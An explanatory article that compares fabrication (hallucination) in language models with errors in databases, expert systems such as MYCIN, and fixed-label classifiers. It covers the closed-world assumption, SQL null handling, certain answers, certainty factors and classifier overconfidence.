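# Truthfulness in open-ended generation compared with databases, expert systems and classifiers

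## Four kinds of system and what each can get wrong

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that learn from a huge body of text and then write new text. They sometimes produce statements that no source supports, such as references to books or court cases that don't exist. Most researchers call this failure hallucination. Databases, expert systems and classifiers are older ways of answering questions, and they rarely fail in this way. One explanation is that they can only give answers that somebody fixed in advance, while a language model can write anything. A system's output space is the set of all answers it can give, so this explanation attributes hallucination to an open output space.

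In a December 2023 post, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described a language model as "100% dreaming" and a search engine as "0% dreaming", because a search engine can only return content that already exists (The Decoder, *Here is an interesting take on LLM hallucinations by Andrej Karpathy*). He added that a language model's false outputs come from the same process as its true ones (post reproduced in Willison, 2023).

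### One question, four routes to an answer

Suppose someone asks when Ana Duarte was born. Duarte is an invented example, a surveyor born on 14 May 1931 whom hardly anyone has written about. Her obscurity matters because the rarer a subject is in a language model's training text, the more likely the model is to fabricate information about it. *PhantomBench* (2026) describes this pattern as well established.

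A database keeps records in named fields. A query for a person's birth date looks for the row with her name and returns whatever the birth-date field contains. If a clerk typed 1913 for 1931, the database returns the wrong year. If there is no such row, the result is empty, which can be interpreted in two ways. The closed-world assumption, which Raymond Reiter formulated in 1978, treats anything that can't be derived from the stored data as false. The open-world assumption treats it as unknown. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the two with a small set of facts about Marie Curie that lists only her Polish citizenship. If a query asks whether she was an Australian citizen, the closed-world answer is "no" and the open-world answer is "unknown". For a missing birth date, only "unknown" makes sense, since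 everyone has one.

An expert system applies if-then rules, usually written with the help of human specialists, to a set of stored facts. *GOFAI meets Generative AI* (2025) names DENDRAL, MYCIN and XCON as early examples from the 1970s and 1980s. Suppose the facts include a marriage record that gives Duarte's age as 24 on 2 June 1955, and a rule converts ages into birth dates. The system then concludes that she was born between 3 June 1930 and 2 June 1931. Nobody entered that range, but it follows from the record and the rule. If no rule applies, the system reports that it has no conclusion.

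A classifier is a learned function that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. For birthdays, the list would have 366 labels, one for each calendar day. The classifier computes a probability for every label and returns the most probable one. Because the probabilities always sum to 1, it returns a date, say 3 August, even if nothing in the training examples bears on Duarte.

A language model produces a date by sampling from probabilities it learned from text. Developers cut a large collection of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They then adjust the model's parameters, often billions of numbers, so that it assigns a high probability to the token that comes next. To do this, they minimise the average of −log p̂(x) over texts x drawn from the training distribution p, where p̂(x) is the probability that the model gives to x. The result is a base model, a language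 model trained only to match the distribution of its training text. To generate text, software draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it and repeats. After the words "Ana Duarte was born on", the model is very likely to produce a date. But training may not have made 14 May more likely than other days, in which case the model could produce any of many dates.

Post-training is the training that turns a base model into an assistant. Developers train the model on sample dialogues and reward answers that people or other programs rate highly. They can also reward "I don't know". This reduces fabrication but does not end it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the post-trained model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, in the format DD-MM and only if known. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the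 birthday is in autumn. In a follow-up, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the same group (2026) asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek "What does PGGB stand for?" and got three unrelated expansions, all wrong.

### Fabrication and its neighbours

A fabrication is a specific, plausible and false claim that nothing in the system's data or sources supports. "3 August" for Duarte is an example. Many papers use "hallucination" loosely for roughly the same thing. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) audited 91 papers with the word in their titles, from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. In a small survey of 24 first authors, 23 thought that researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and 4 had done so in their own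 work. The distinction matters because a reader who sees "maybe 3 August, but I am not sure" can tell that the date may be wrong, which is not clear from a bare "3 August". Kim and colleagues also cite an earlier survey in which about 40% of researchers preferred the word "fabrication".

Other failures can look the same in the output. The clerk's 1913 is specific, plausible and false, but a system that returns it is repeating its data accurately. A popular misconception is also a repeated falsehood, but a more widespread one. *HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of training text that contains both news reports of Barack Obama's birth in Hawaii and conspiracy sites that place it in Kenya. A model that outputs "Kenya" has reproduced something in its data. An outdated fact, such as the address of a person who has since moved, was true when somebody wrote it down.

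A system can also leave out a fact without stating anything false. *Language Models As or For Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Yates and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who has French and US citizenship. Wikidata, a public collection of structured facts, listed only his French citizenship. GPT-3, then one of the largest language models, gave France a probability of 67% and Canada, which is wrong, 26%, with very little left for the United States. Wikidata's answer was only incomplete, while GPT-3's was also partly false. A single text can contain both kinds of error. Marcus's *Why DO large language models hallucinate?* examines an AI-written biography of the actor Harry Shearer that gave a made-up name for his character in *This is Spinal Tap* and left out that he co-wrote the film.

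Telling a fabrication from a repeated falsehood requires access to the training text. Ravichander and colleagues collected the names of software packages that models had used in code but that do not exist in the official Python index, then searched for those names in training text. For OLMo, whose developers published its data, they found 28 of 73 names. For Llama-3-70B, whose training data is undisclosed, they searched a public web corpus instead and found 21 of 29. Some were names of local files or abandoned packages, so a fair share of the apparent inventions were real strings used out of context. For fictitious meetings between historical figures, by contrast, the two names rarely occurred together in any document.

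Ravichander and colleagues use "fabrication" only for cases where the training data contained neither the correct fact nor the incorrect one. This definition is too narrow for a comparison with databases, because a model that outputs the date 3 August when its training text gives 14 May has also made an unsupported claim. A working database with the right record would not have made that error.

### Truth and source-relative correctness

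An answer has source-relative correctness if it follows from the stored data or the cited source, whether or not that source is true. "14 May 1913" is correct relative to the clerk's database but false about Duarte. A language model may also land on 14 May by luck, giving an answer that is true but doesn't follow from any data or source. Databases and expert systems provide source-relative correctness, but for their answers to be true, somebody must also have entered true records and sound rules.

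Much disagreement about hallucination arises because people don't state which of the two standards they have chosen to apply. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, imagine a model that is given a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and is then asked where Holmes lives. It answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. Someone who studies summarisation would count this answer as a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who studies general question answering would not, because it is true.

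Their remedy is to define hallucination as error against a reference world. The evaluator first specifies that world, W, which may be a document, a database, a simulated game or the real world as authoritative records describe it. A view function states which part of W the model can see, and a conflict policy P states which source wins when sources disagree. A truth function T then assigns every claim c, made in response to an input x, one of three values:

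T(x, c) ∈ {true, false, unknown}

An output is a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false in the reference world W. The claim "1913" is true if W is the clerk's database and false if W is the civil register. If W has no entry for Duarte, any birthday is classed as unknown, so even a baseless one does not count as a hallucination. The closed-world assumption would class it as false instead. To catch an invented birthday, the evaluator therefore needs either a reference world that contains the real one or a rule that treats unsupported claims as errors.

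Liu and colleagues want the term to cover only mistaken internal pictures of the world. They exclude cases where a model carries signs of uncertainty but training has pushed it towards confident answers. Under the formula, however, a false date counts whatever produced it. This is an advantage when comparing systems by their outputs, because one can establish that a date is fabricated before looking for the cause.

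### What "closed" can mean

People who call databases and classifiers closed systems may have any of five properties in mind.

A system has a fixed output space if one could list all its possible answers in advance. A classifier is the simplest example. A database's output space is fixed only while its contents stay the same, because each new row adds possible answers.

An exact store keeps each fact unchanged and lets users check whether it contains a given fact. A lossy memory, its opposite, keeps less information than exact storage would need; a language model's parameters are the main example. Razniewski and colleagues point out that nobody can list the facts in a language model or look one up. GPT-3's parameters gave "London" a probability of 83% as Alan Turing's birthplace, but the model contained no record of that fact.

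Whether data is complete depends on how the store relates to the world. Let K be the set of stored statements and Kⁱ the ideal set of all true statements in the domain. In the terms of Razniewski and colleagues, K is correct if K ⊆ Kⁱ, and it is complete for a query σ if σ(K) = σ(Kⁱ), meaning the query returns the same statements from both. A correct store may therefore still lack most of what is true. A company can have a complete list of its own employees, but a general store such as Wikidata cannot be complete.

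Machine-learning researchers use "closed world" to mean a test environment that resembles the training data, which is unrelated to Reiter's rule about missing records. In *Open-World Continual Learning* (2023), it means that training has covered every class of object the system will meet in use. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) uses it for the assumption that test data come from the same distribution as training data. "Open world" also varies in meaning. In *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025), it refers to unbounded space, time and tasks.

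The remaining property is a reliable "not found" signal. *The Life Cycle of Knowledge in Big Language Models* (2023) observes that structured stores can identify the queries they cannot answer, whereas the language models of the time hardly could. Wikidata can even record an absence, as in its entry stating that Alan Turing, who never married, had no spouse. GPT-3 continued the words "Alan Turing married" with "Sara Lavington".

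| System | Fixed output space | Exact store | Complete data | Use resembles training | Reliable "not found" signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | Yes, for given contents | Yes | Only in limited domains | Does not apply | Yes |
| Expert system | Yes, for given facts and rules | Yes | Rarely | Does not apply | Yes, when no rule yields an answer |
| Classifier | Yes, the list of labels | No | No | Often assumed, not guaranteed | No, unless designers add one |
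| Language model | No | No | No | Not guaranteed | No; post-training adds an imperfect one |

### The argument and its rivals

Written out as premises, the explanation from openness runs as follows:

1. Closed systems (databases, expert systems and classifiers) do not fabricate.
2. Language models do fabricate, and they differ from closed systems in having an open output space.
3. Therefore the open output space is the cause of fabrication.

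The inference works only if the output space is the only relevant difference between the systems, and the table lists several others. A database differs from a language model in its store and its "not found" signal as much as in its range of answers. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that would never hallucinate because it answers a fixed set of questions from stored answers, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and says "I don't know" to everything else. That system is closed in nearly every sense, so we can't tell from it which kind of closure prevents hallucination.

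The classifier is the awkward case because it has the fixed output space but lacks the exact store and the signal. If "3 August" counts as a fabrication, then closed systems can fabricate, and it is easier to defend the weaker claim that narrower systems fabricate less. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) describes open-ended dialogue systems as prone to unsupported content. It adds that more constrained systems, such as those that book flights from a structured database, can still hallucinate when their data are incomplete or misclassified.

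There are three main rival causes. The first is learning from limited data. A learner has little evidence about a fact that is absent from the training text or appears there only once, and Kalai and colleagues use this to derive a lower bound on base models' errors. The second is lossy memory, which could produce false answers even about facts that the training text contained. Marcus comes close to this diagnosis when he writes that language models lack "a database of records". The third is training and grading that reward guessing. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so guessing a birthday at random, with about one chance in 365 of being right, scores better on average than admitting ignorance. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives the example of guessing "September 10".

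Each possible cause of fabrication calls for a different fix. If the cause is the open output space, restricting a model to a list of permitted answers should stop the fabrication. If it is missing data or lossy memory, grounding, which means making answers depend on supplied documents or records, should help more. If it is rewards for guessing, developers should reward abstention, or declining to answer. Abstention lowers coverage, the share of questions a system answers. The size of the drop depends partly on calibration, which is how closely a system's stated or implied probabilities match how often its claims are true. A poorly calibrated system will withhold good answers along with bad ones.

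## Databases and expert systems

Databases only partly fit the premise of the argument from openness, that closed systems do not fabricate. They do not fabricate when a query asks what is in the records, but they can when it asks what is not in them, because they then treat missing information as evidence that something is false. Expert systems have rules for only a narrow subject, and they often cannot detect that a question falls outside it.

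### What a missing record means

Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, gives the example of a database with four teachers (a, b, c and d) and three students (A, B and C). It stores who teaches whom:

| Teacher | Student |
|---|---|
| a | A |
| a | B |
| b | B |
| c | C |

The answer to "Who teaches B?" is {a, b}. Under the open-world assumption, the database returns only what it can prove from the stored facts, so the answer to "Who does not teach B?" is the empty set. Most people would answer c and d, but the table doesn't state that either of them does not teach B. The database could return {c, d} only if it also stored the negative facts. There are 4 × 3 = 12 possible pairs, so it would need 8 negative facts in addition to the 4 positive ones. In most real databases, negative facts outnumber positive ones by far more.

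The closed-world assumption supplies the negative facts automatically. Let DB be the stored facts and rules, and let P(t) be any basic statement, such as Teach(c, B). Reiter defines a further set

N = {¬P(t) : DB does not prove P(t)}

and answers queries from DB and N together. DB proves neither Teach(c, B) nor Teach(d, B), so N contains the negation of both and the answer becomes {c, d}. Nobody has to write N out. Reiter shows that a system can break a query into simple positive lookups and combine their results. Here it looks up the teachers of B and subtracts them from the list of all teachers. For an ordinary table of facts, the two assumptions give different answers only when a query contains a negation.

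An airline can safely use the closed-world assumption because it lists all its flights. If no entry connects Vancouver with Toulouse by Air Canada flight 103, the flight does not go there. But Reiter warns that the assumption "presumes total knowledge about the domain being represented". If nobody knows whether a teaches C, leaving the pair out of the table is a mistake, because the database will treat "a teaches C" as false.

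Suppose that d does teach B but a secretary has not entered the lesson yet. The closed-world answer still includes d. The claim "d does not teach B" is specific, plausible and false, and it rests only on a missing entry in the table. Whether it is a fabrication depends on whether the closed-world assumption counts as part of the system's data. If it does, the answer has source-relative correctness, and the fault lies with whoever treated the table as complete. If it does not, the answer is fabricated. A fixed output space does not prevent the error in either case, because d is one of the four names the query could return.

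### When the assumption contradicts the data

The closed-world assumption can also make a consistent database inconsistent. Reiter's example is a database that contains only the statement "P(a) or P(b)". Neither P(a) nor P(b) can be proved from it, so the assumption adds the negation of both, which contradicts the stored statement. Ana Duarte's marriage record could cause the same problem. It places her birth between June 1930 and June 1931, so someone might store "born in 1930 or born in 1931". Neither year can be proved, so the assumption would add that she was born in neither. In classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so this database could then prove any birthday.

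Horn databases avoid the problem. They may contain plain facts, rules of the form "if these conditions hold, then this holds", and denials, but no statement with a choice between two conclusions. Reiter proves that a consistent Horn database stays consistent under the closed-world assumption. This is because DB and N are both true in a world where the provable statements are true and all others are false. Every stored fact holds there, and so does every rule, because if its conditions are provable, so is its conclusion. A denial could fail only if DB proved what it denies, in which case DB was already inconsistent.

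Ordinary tables are Horn databases. This keeps them consistent, but it also means they cannot express "1930 or 1931". Under the open-world assumption, a database that allows such statements can give hedged answers. In another of Reiter's examples, everyone is in city B or city V, and the answer to "Where is everybody?" includes the entry that person c is in one or the other. Under the closed-world assumption, every answer is definite, so a database cannot give an answer like "maybe 3 August".

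### Negation as failure

Clark (1978), in *Negation as Failure*, turned the same idea into a rule of inference for programs made of if-then rules. If every possible proof of P fails, the program may infer not-P. The textbook section *Complete Knowledge Assumption* gives the example of a program for choosing holidays, which concludes that a resort is away from the beach if it cannot prove that the resort is on the beach. The program therefore draws this conclusion about any resort with no details. If someone then adds the fact that the resort is on the beach, the program no longer draws it. Logicians call such reasoning non-monotonic because new facts can remove old conclusions, which cannot happen in classical logic.

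The justification is that the rules for a statement are supposed to cover every case in which it is true. If a program contains the rules "a if b₁", "a if b₂" and so on up to "a if bₙ", its completed version reads

a ↔ b₁ ∨ b₂ ∨ … ∨ bₙ

which means that a is true if and only if at least one of the conditions is. A statement with no rules at all becomes false. Clark showed that negation as failure yields only negations that follow from the completed version. Jaffar (1983), in *Completeness of the Negation as Failure Rule*, proved the converse for Horn programs, so that the rule finds every basic negation that follows. This is an exact guarantee, but it applies to the completed program, and a programmer who forgot a case will get false negations from it. Sometimes there is no answer at all. If the only rule is "p if p", the search for a proof never ends, and the program concludes nothing about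 p.

### What a query guarantees

When a query has no negation and its tables have no empty cells, every answer follows from the data. Each value in the result comes from the stored data or from a calculation that the query specifies, such as a sum. An empty result from such a query has a defined meaning under both the closed-world and the open-world assumption.

None of this guarantees that the records are true or complete, or that the query matches what the user wanted to know. A mismatch is a particular risk when a language model has translated the user's question into the query.

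Few databases are complete, but many are complete for part of their subject, and their designers can declare which part. Suppose a school declares Reiter's table complete for student B only. If the list of teachers is also complete, "Who does not teach B?" has the reliable answer {c, d}. "Who does not teach C?" would give {a, b, d} under the closed-world assumption, but without a declaration for C the right answer is "unknown". Razniewski and colleagues' definition of completeness allows for this because it applies to one query at a time.

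Declarations also show what happens when a query combines complete and incomplete tables. Suppose the school also has a table of teachers with first-aid certificates, which may lack some names. A search for teachers of B who hold a certificate returns only correct names but may miss some. A search for teachers of B who do not hold one may return people who do. Missing entries can therefore make a query omit correct answers, or return false ones if it selects people because they are absent from the table. Language models that answer from retrieved documents can make similar errors when the relevant document is missing.

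### How SQL invents an answer

SQL, the standard language for querying relational databases, marks an empty cell as NULL. *Troubles with Nulls, Views from the Users* (Toussaint, Guagliardo and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 175 database users. More than 80% of those who answered encountered nulls often or regularly. Nearly all agreed that a null can mean no value applies, and a majority thought it can also stand for an unknown value. An empty date of death, for example, may mean that the person is alive or that nobody recorded the date.

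Guagliardo and Libkin show in *Correctness of SQL Queries on Databases with Nulls* how a single null can lead to a false answer. Their example is a bookshop with three orders (Ord1, Ord2 and Ord3) and two customers, John (Cust1) and Mary (Cust2). The Payments table shows that Cust1 paid for Ord1 and Cust2 paid for Ord2. A query for customers who have not placed an order returns nothing, which is correct. If NULL replaces Ord2 in Payments, the same query returns Cust2, even though the table still shows that Mary paid for an order.

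For each customer, the query looks for a payment whose order number appears in the table of orders, and returns the customer if it finds none. For Mary, the database compares NULL with Ord1, Ord2 and Ord3. SQL has three truth values (true, false and unknown), and all three comparisons give "unknown". The search keeps only rows for which the condition is true, so it drops the unknown ones as if they were false. It finds no match, so the query returns Mary in error.

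Libkin (2015), in *SQL's Three-Valued Logic and Certain Answers*, traces such errors to SQL's treatment of unknown as false. Let 1 stand for true, 0 for false and ½ for unknown. Negation turns x into 1 − x, so the negation of an unknown statement should be 1 − ½ = ½, or unknown. But SQL replaces ½ with 0 before applying the negation, so the result is 1 − 0 = 1, or true.

"Cust2 has not placed an order" is a fabrication, since it is false and nothing in the data supports it. A missing value and a rule that turns "unknown" into "false" cause the error. An open output space cannot be the cause, since the query can only return customers who are in the table. SQL can also omit correct answers. A search for customers whose payment was for Ord2 or for something other than Ord2 leaves Mary out, although her payment must have been for one or the other.

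### Certain answers

Database theorists use certain answers as the standard of correctness for data with gaps. An answer is certain if it remains in the result however one fills in the missing values. Let D be a database with nulls and C(D) the set of all complete databases that one can get by replacing its nulls with values. For a query Q,

cert(Q, D) = ⋂ {Q(D′) : D′ ∈ C(D)}

Mary is not a certain answer, because she drops out of the result if the missing order is Ord2. Guagliardo and Libkin call any returned answer that is not certain a false positive. Such an answer may still be true, so a count of false positives may overstate the number of false answers.

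Certain answers are hard to compute because the missing values can be filled in so many ways. A database with n nulls and k candidate values for each has kⁿ possible completions. A single completion that removes an answer shows that the answer is not certain, but proving it certain requires ruling out every such completion. Guagliardo and Libkin note that the problem is coNP-hard for most reasonable interpretations of nulls, which means it is at least as hard as any problem that asks for confirmation that no solution exists, where a proposed solution could be checked quickly.

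Map colouring shows why certain answers are hard to compute. A database can store a network of linked points, with the colour of each point recorded as a null. A user can then ask whether any two linked points share a colour, or any point has a colour other than red, green or blue. "Yes" is a certain answer exactly when there is no way to colour the network with those three colours so that linked points always differ. A database that always found the certain answers would therefore solve the three-colouring problem, for which no fast general method is known. SQL was designed for speed, and its evaluation of such queries falls into AC⁰, a small class of problems that parallel computers can solve very quickly, so it provably cannot compute certain answers in general.

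SQL's answers are always certain when a query contains no negation in any form. To find out how often other queries go wrong, Guagliardo and Libkin used TPC-H, a standard benchmark that imitates a company's records of customers, orders and suppliers. They chose queries with negated subqueries, some of them adapted from a database textbook. They blanked out between 0.5% and 10% of the values in columns that allow nulls, and generated 100 databases at each rate. Every query returned false positives, even at 0.5%. In the most extreme cases nearly all the answers were false positives, though other queries seemed more robust. The measured false-positive rates are minimums, because the detection programs could miss some false positives. But the rates are a poor guide to SQL queries in general, because the test used only queries of a kind prone to fail.

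The correction treats a missing value as a possible match. Inside the negated part of a query, the condition "A = B" becomes "A = B or A is null or B is null". Mary's payment then counts as a possible match for an order, so the query no longer returns her. The corrected query returns only certain answers. It may miss some in principle, but it missed none in the tests.

For half of the queries, the corrected version took less than 4% longer to run. Some corrected queries were more than a thousand times faster, because the originals had spent most of their time searching for incorrect answers. Others took twice as long as the originals on a one-gigabyte database and about four times as long on a ten-gigabyte one. An earlier correction with the same theoretical guarantee was impractical because it ran out of memory for some queries on databases of fewer than a thousand rows.

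The guarantee is therefore available for a large class of queries, but standard SQL does not provide it. *Coping with Incomplete Data* (Console, Guagliardo and colleagues, 2020) describes the solutions used in practice as ad hoc. It isn't clear that all users would want certain answers. Most respondents to the survey by Toussaint and colleagues accepted SQL's answers to simple queries, but many were dissatisfied when a query involved negation or totals. Some wanted more rows in the result, others fewer rows with stronger guarantees, and others just a warning.

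### MYCIN's rules and vocabulary

MYCIN, an expert system developed at Stanford University in the 1970s, advised physicians on antibiotics for bacteremia (bacteria in the blood) and meningitis. One of its if-then rules for meningitis has seven conditions, including that the infection is fungal, that no organisms were visible on the stained sample, and that the patient has visited an area where a particular fungus is common. If all seven hold, the rule gives "suggestive evidence (.5)" that a different fungus, cryptococcus, is not one of the causes.

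The number 0.5 is a certainty factor, a measure of the weight of evidence on a scale from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). When two rules support the same conclusion with positive factors x and y, MYCIN combined them as x + y(1 − x), so that 0.5 and 0.4 give 0.7. These numbers are not probabilities, and a conclusion with a factor of 0.7 need not be right 70% of the time. MYCIN's decisions depended more on the content of its rules than on the certainty factors. *The Problem of Evaluation*, a chapter in the MYCIN team's book about the project, reports that the program's decisions changed very little over a wide range of factors.

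MYCIN worked backwards from the conclusions it needed and asked the user for facts that its rules required. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, another chapter of the book, reports that most questions called for one or two words, so the program did not have to interpret free text. MYCIN's vocabulary covered bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments. McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, points out that it did not include illness, death, doctors or hospitals.

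A physician could also ask why MYCIN had asked a question or how it had reached a conclusion. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* describes how every question arose from a rule the program was evaluating, so displaying that rule in English partly justified the question. Some rules carried an author's name, a short justification and a reference to the medical literature. MYCIN could print only references that somebody had typed in, so it could repeat a mistaken reference but not invent one.

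These explanations could show that a conclusion followed from the rules, but not that the rules were true. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* argues that such rules condense underlying models of disease, and that only those models can support them. For example, the one-sentence justification for the rule about cryptococcus stated that some groups of patients are more susceptible to meningitis from the other fungus, but did not explain why.

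### The 1979 evaluation

In two earlier studies, experts approved of about 75% of MYCIN's advice on bacteremia. The evaluators knew they were judging a computer program, which may have led some to apply stricter standards. The developers also did not know what rating a human specialist would have received.

Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) addressed both problems in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods selected ten difficult cases of meningitis from the records of a county hospital. The researchers ran MYCIN on a written summary of each case and gave the same summaries to five Stanford faculty specialists, a research fellow in infectious diseases, a resident and a medical student. They added the treatment each patient had actually received, which made ten prescriptions per case.

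Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all the prescriptions, which the researchers presented in random order and a standard format without revealing that one prescriber was a computer program. A prescription counted as acceptable if the specialist judged it either equivalent to his own choice or an acceptable alternative to it.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases that a majority of evaluators approved, out of 10 | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable organism |
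|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists | 34 to 50 (42.5% to 62.5%) | 3 to 5 | 0 or 1 |
| Infectious disease fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Actual treatment | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN received the highest rating, but it had only two more acceptable ratings than the best faculty specialist, and ten cases are too few to show that it was better. The result does support the claim that its advice was comparable to that of specialists. In the three cases where MYCIN failed to win majority approval, it had prescribed penicillin alone, and the evaluators who objected mostly preferred a combination of two drugs. None of these disagreements about treatment involved an invented drug or organism.

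The standard was uncertain, since *The Problem of Evaluation* reports that in about 4 out of 10 instances two evaluators would disagree about whether a prescription was acceptable. When the team used the evaluators' ratings to score one another's prescriptions, the average was 69.9%, slightly above MYCIN's 65%. The developers accepted that MYCIN would count as correct whenever it agreed with the experts, even if both turned out to be wrong. Expert opinion was therefore what Liu and colleagues call the reference world. All ten cases were also within the subject the rules covered, so the study could not show how MYCIN would perform outside it.

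### Outside the rules

In McCarthy's example, a user tells MYCIN that a patient has the cholera bacterium in the intestines, and MYCIN recommends two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died of cholera long before the course was over. McCarthy adds that a physician would presumably know to treat the diarrhoea as well. MYCIN's recommendation follows from its rules, and tetracycline does act against the bacteria, so the recommendation is not a fabrication. It is dangerous because it omits treatment for the diarrhoea, and MYCIN could not represent that danger because its vocabulary did not include death.

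MYCIN could reject words outside its vocabulary. Legionnaires' disease was not understood until after the program was finished, and McCarthy reports that MYCIN answered "unrecognized response" when users entered new bacteria. This is a reliable "not found" signal, like a database's. The cholera bacterium passed this check because its name was in the vocabulary. The check could not detect a familiar word used in a situation that the rules did not cover.

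MYCIN's developers anticipated at least one situation in which it lacked the relevant knowledge, and chose to have it answer anyway. In a recorded session, a user asked how to treat pneumococcal pneumonia. MYCIN printed a notice that it could treat only bacteremia, meningitis and cystitis (a bladder infection), and that it would treat all other infections like bacteremia because its knowledge was incomplete. It then listed penicillin and ampicillin as the first choices and recommended 28 days of treatment. The notice showed readers that the advice came from rules for a different infection. The cholera recommendation, as McCarthy describes it, had no such warning.

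A correct rule could also stop applying as medicine changed. Yu and colleagues counted MYCIN's up-to-date knowledge among its strengths. For one of the ten cases, the recommended drug combination had appeared only in recent issues of specialist journals. But active research on the program ended in late 1978, and *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* reports that its knowledge became "rapidly outdated" over the next five years, especially on antibiotics. A new generation of drugs called cephalosporins had changed the treatment of several common infections. Nobody ever used MYCIN in routine patient care, but a physician who consulted it in 1983 would have received advice from 1978, with explanations that still matched the rules exactly.

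## Classifiers with a fixed list of labels

Classifiers are a better test of the argument from openness than databases or expert systems, because they learn from examples as language models do but can answer only with a label from a list. If fabrication required an open output space, a classifier would never fabricate.

### Scores and forced choice

Suppose a network has learned from photographs of cats and dogs, and somebody shows it a toaster. It computes a score for each label, say 4 for "cat" and 0 for "dog". The softmax function then turns the scores s₁ to sₙ into probabilities:

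pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ))

Here exp(4) is about 54.6 and exp(0) is 1, so the probability of "cat" is 54.6 / 55.6, or 98%.

This figure only compares the two labels. Adding the same amount to both scores changes nothing, so scores of −96 and −100 would also give 98%. Softmax therefore has no output for "neither". Training doesn't add one, because it minimises −log p for the correct label and every training photograph has a correct label. The network therefore learns what separates cats from dogs, which is less than what makes something a cat. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an aeroplane, which a cat-dog classifier may confidently mislabel if the picture contains features that distinguish the two animals.

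### Closed-set and open-set recognition

In closed-set recognition, every class that appears in testing also appeared in training. In open-set recognition, new classes can turn up, and the system needs to be able to answer "unknown". Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, in *Toward Open Set Recognition* (2013), formalised the distinction and proposed a measure of how open a task is:

openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes / (testing classes + target classes))

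Target classes are the ones the system has to identify. For a cat-dog classifier that is shown only cats and dogs, openness is 1 − √(4/4) = 0. If it is shown 100 kinds of object, openness is 1 − √(4/102), or about 80%, even though the classifier still has the same two labels. Openness in this sense mainly describes a system's inputs, while the argument from openness is about its possible outputs.

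Scheirer and colleagues illustrate the problem with a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, which separates dogs from frogs and birds by a flat boundary. It labels everything on one side of the boundary "dog", however little it resembles the dogs in the training data, and that may well include a raccoon. They define open space risk as the share of the region labelled "dog" that lies far from any known dog. To reduce it, they add a second boundary, so that the label covers only the space between the two. Deep networks have the same problem. They confidently label images that people find meaningless, and Bendale and Boult (2016) blame this on forced choice.

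### Confidence far from the training data

A classifier with labels such as "cat" and "dog" won't necessarily give them nearly equal scores when shown a toaster. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that a common type of network assigns one label a very high probability for some very unfamiliar inputs. ReLU networks apply the function max(0, t) between layers, so each score is a piecewise linear function of the input, with finitely many pieces. If an input x is multiplied by a growing number α, it eventually stays within one piece, where each score changes at a constant rate and the gaps between scores grow with α. If "cat" and "dog" are the only labels and "cat" leads by 0.4α, its probability is 60% at α = 1, 98% at α = 10 and 99.97% at α = 20. The top probability approaches 100% in almost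 every direction, provided that no two labels' scores change at identical rates. Dividing all scores by a constant, a common way to reduce overconfidence, only means that α must be larger to reach the same probability.

The theorem applies only to inputs that can grow without limit. Pixel brightness is bounded, so Hein and colleagues also tested ordinary images. A network trained on CIFAR-10, which contains images of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, gave its top label an average probability of 95% on new images of those kinds. On photographs of house numbers, the average was still 80%. Extra training to give all labels equal probability on noise images lowered this average to 26% without raising the error rate on the original task. But on CIFAR-100, which contains other animals and everyday objects, the average stayed at 76%.

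A fixed list of labels does not by itself produce this confidence. Hein and colleagues also prove that radial basis function networks, whose scores depend on the distance to training examples, give each of K labels a probability close to 1/K far from the data. Ordinary networks sometimes behave similarly. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found on eight image and text datasets that predictions tend to drift towards the base rates of the labels as inputs become less familiar. They explain that unfamiliar inputs produce weaker signals inside the network, so its built-in constants dominate the result. They also found exceptions, such as images altered to mislead the network. The drift makes the probabilities better reflect the network's uncertainty, but it does not stop a system that must choose a label from assigning one to an unfamiliar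 input.

### How well detectors work

Designers can attach a detector to a classifier to flag inputs unlike the training data. Some detectors use the top softmax probability, and others measure how far the network's internal features lie from those of training images. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) tested such detectors on unusually hard images. They started from ImageNet-1k, a standard image collection with 1,000 labels. An earlier re-labelling of its 50,000 validation images had left 2,597 without a label. Two annotators examined each of these, with a third joining for disputed cases, and kept 655 that clearly show something outside the 1,000 labels. One shows a Denison barb, a fish that ImageNet had labelled "electric ray".

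The researchers combined eight classifiers with 21 detectors and set each threshold so that 95% of the images that belong to the list would pass. The best combination also let through 64.4% of the 655 images that don't belong. With the weakest classifier, the best detector let through 80.2%.

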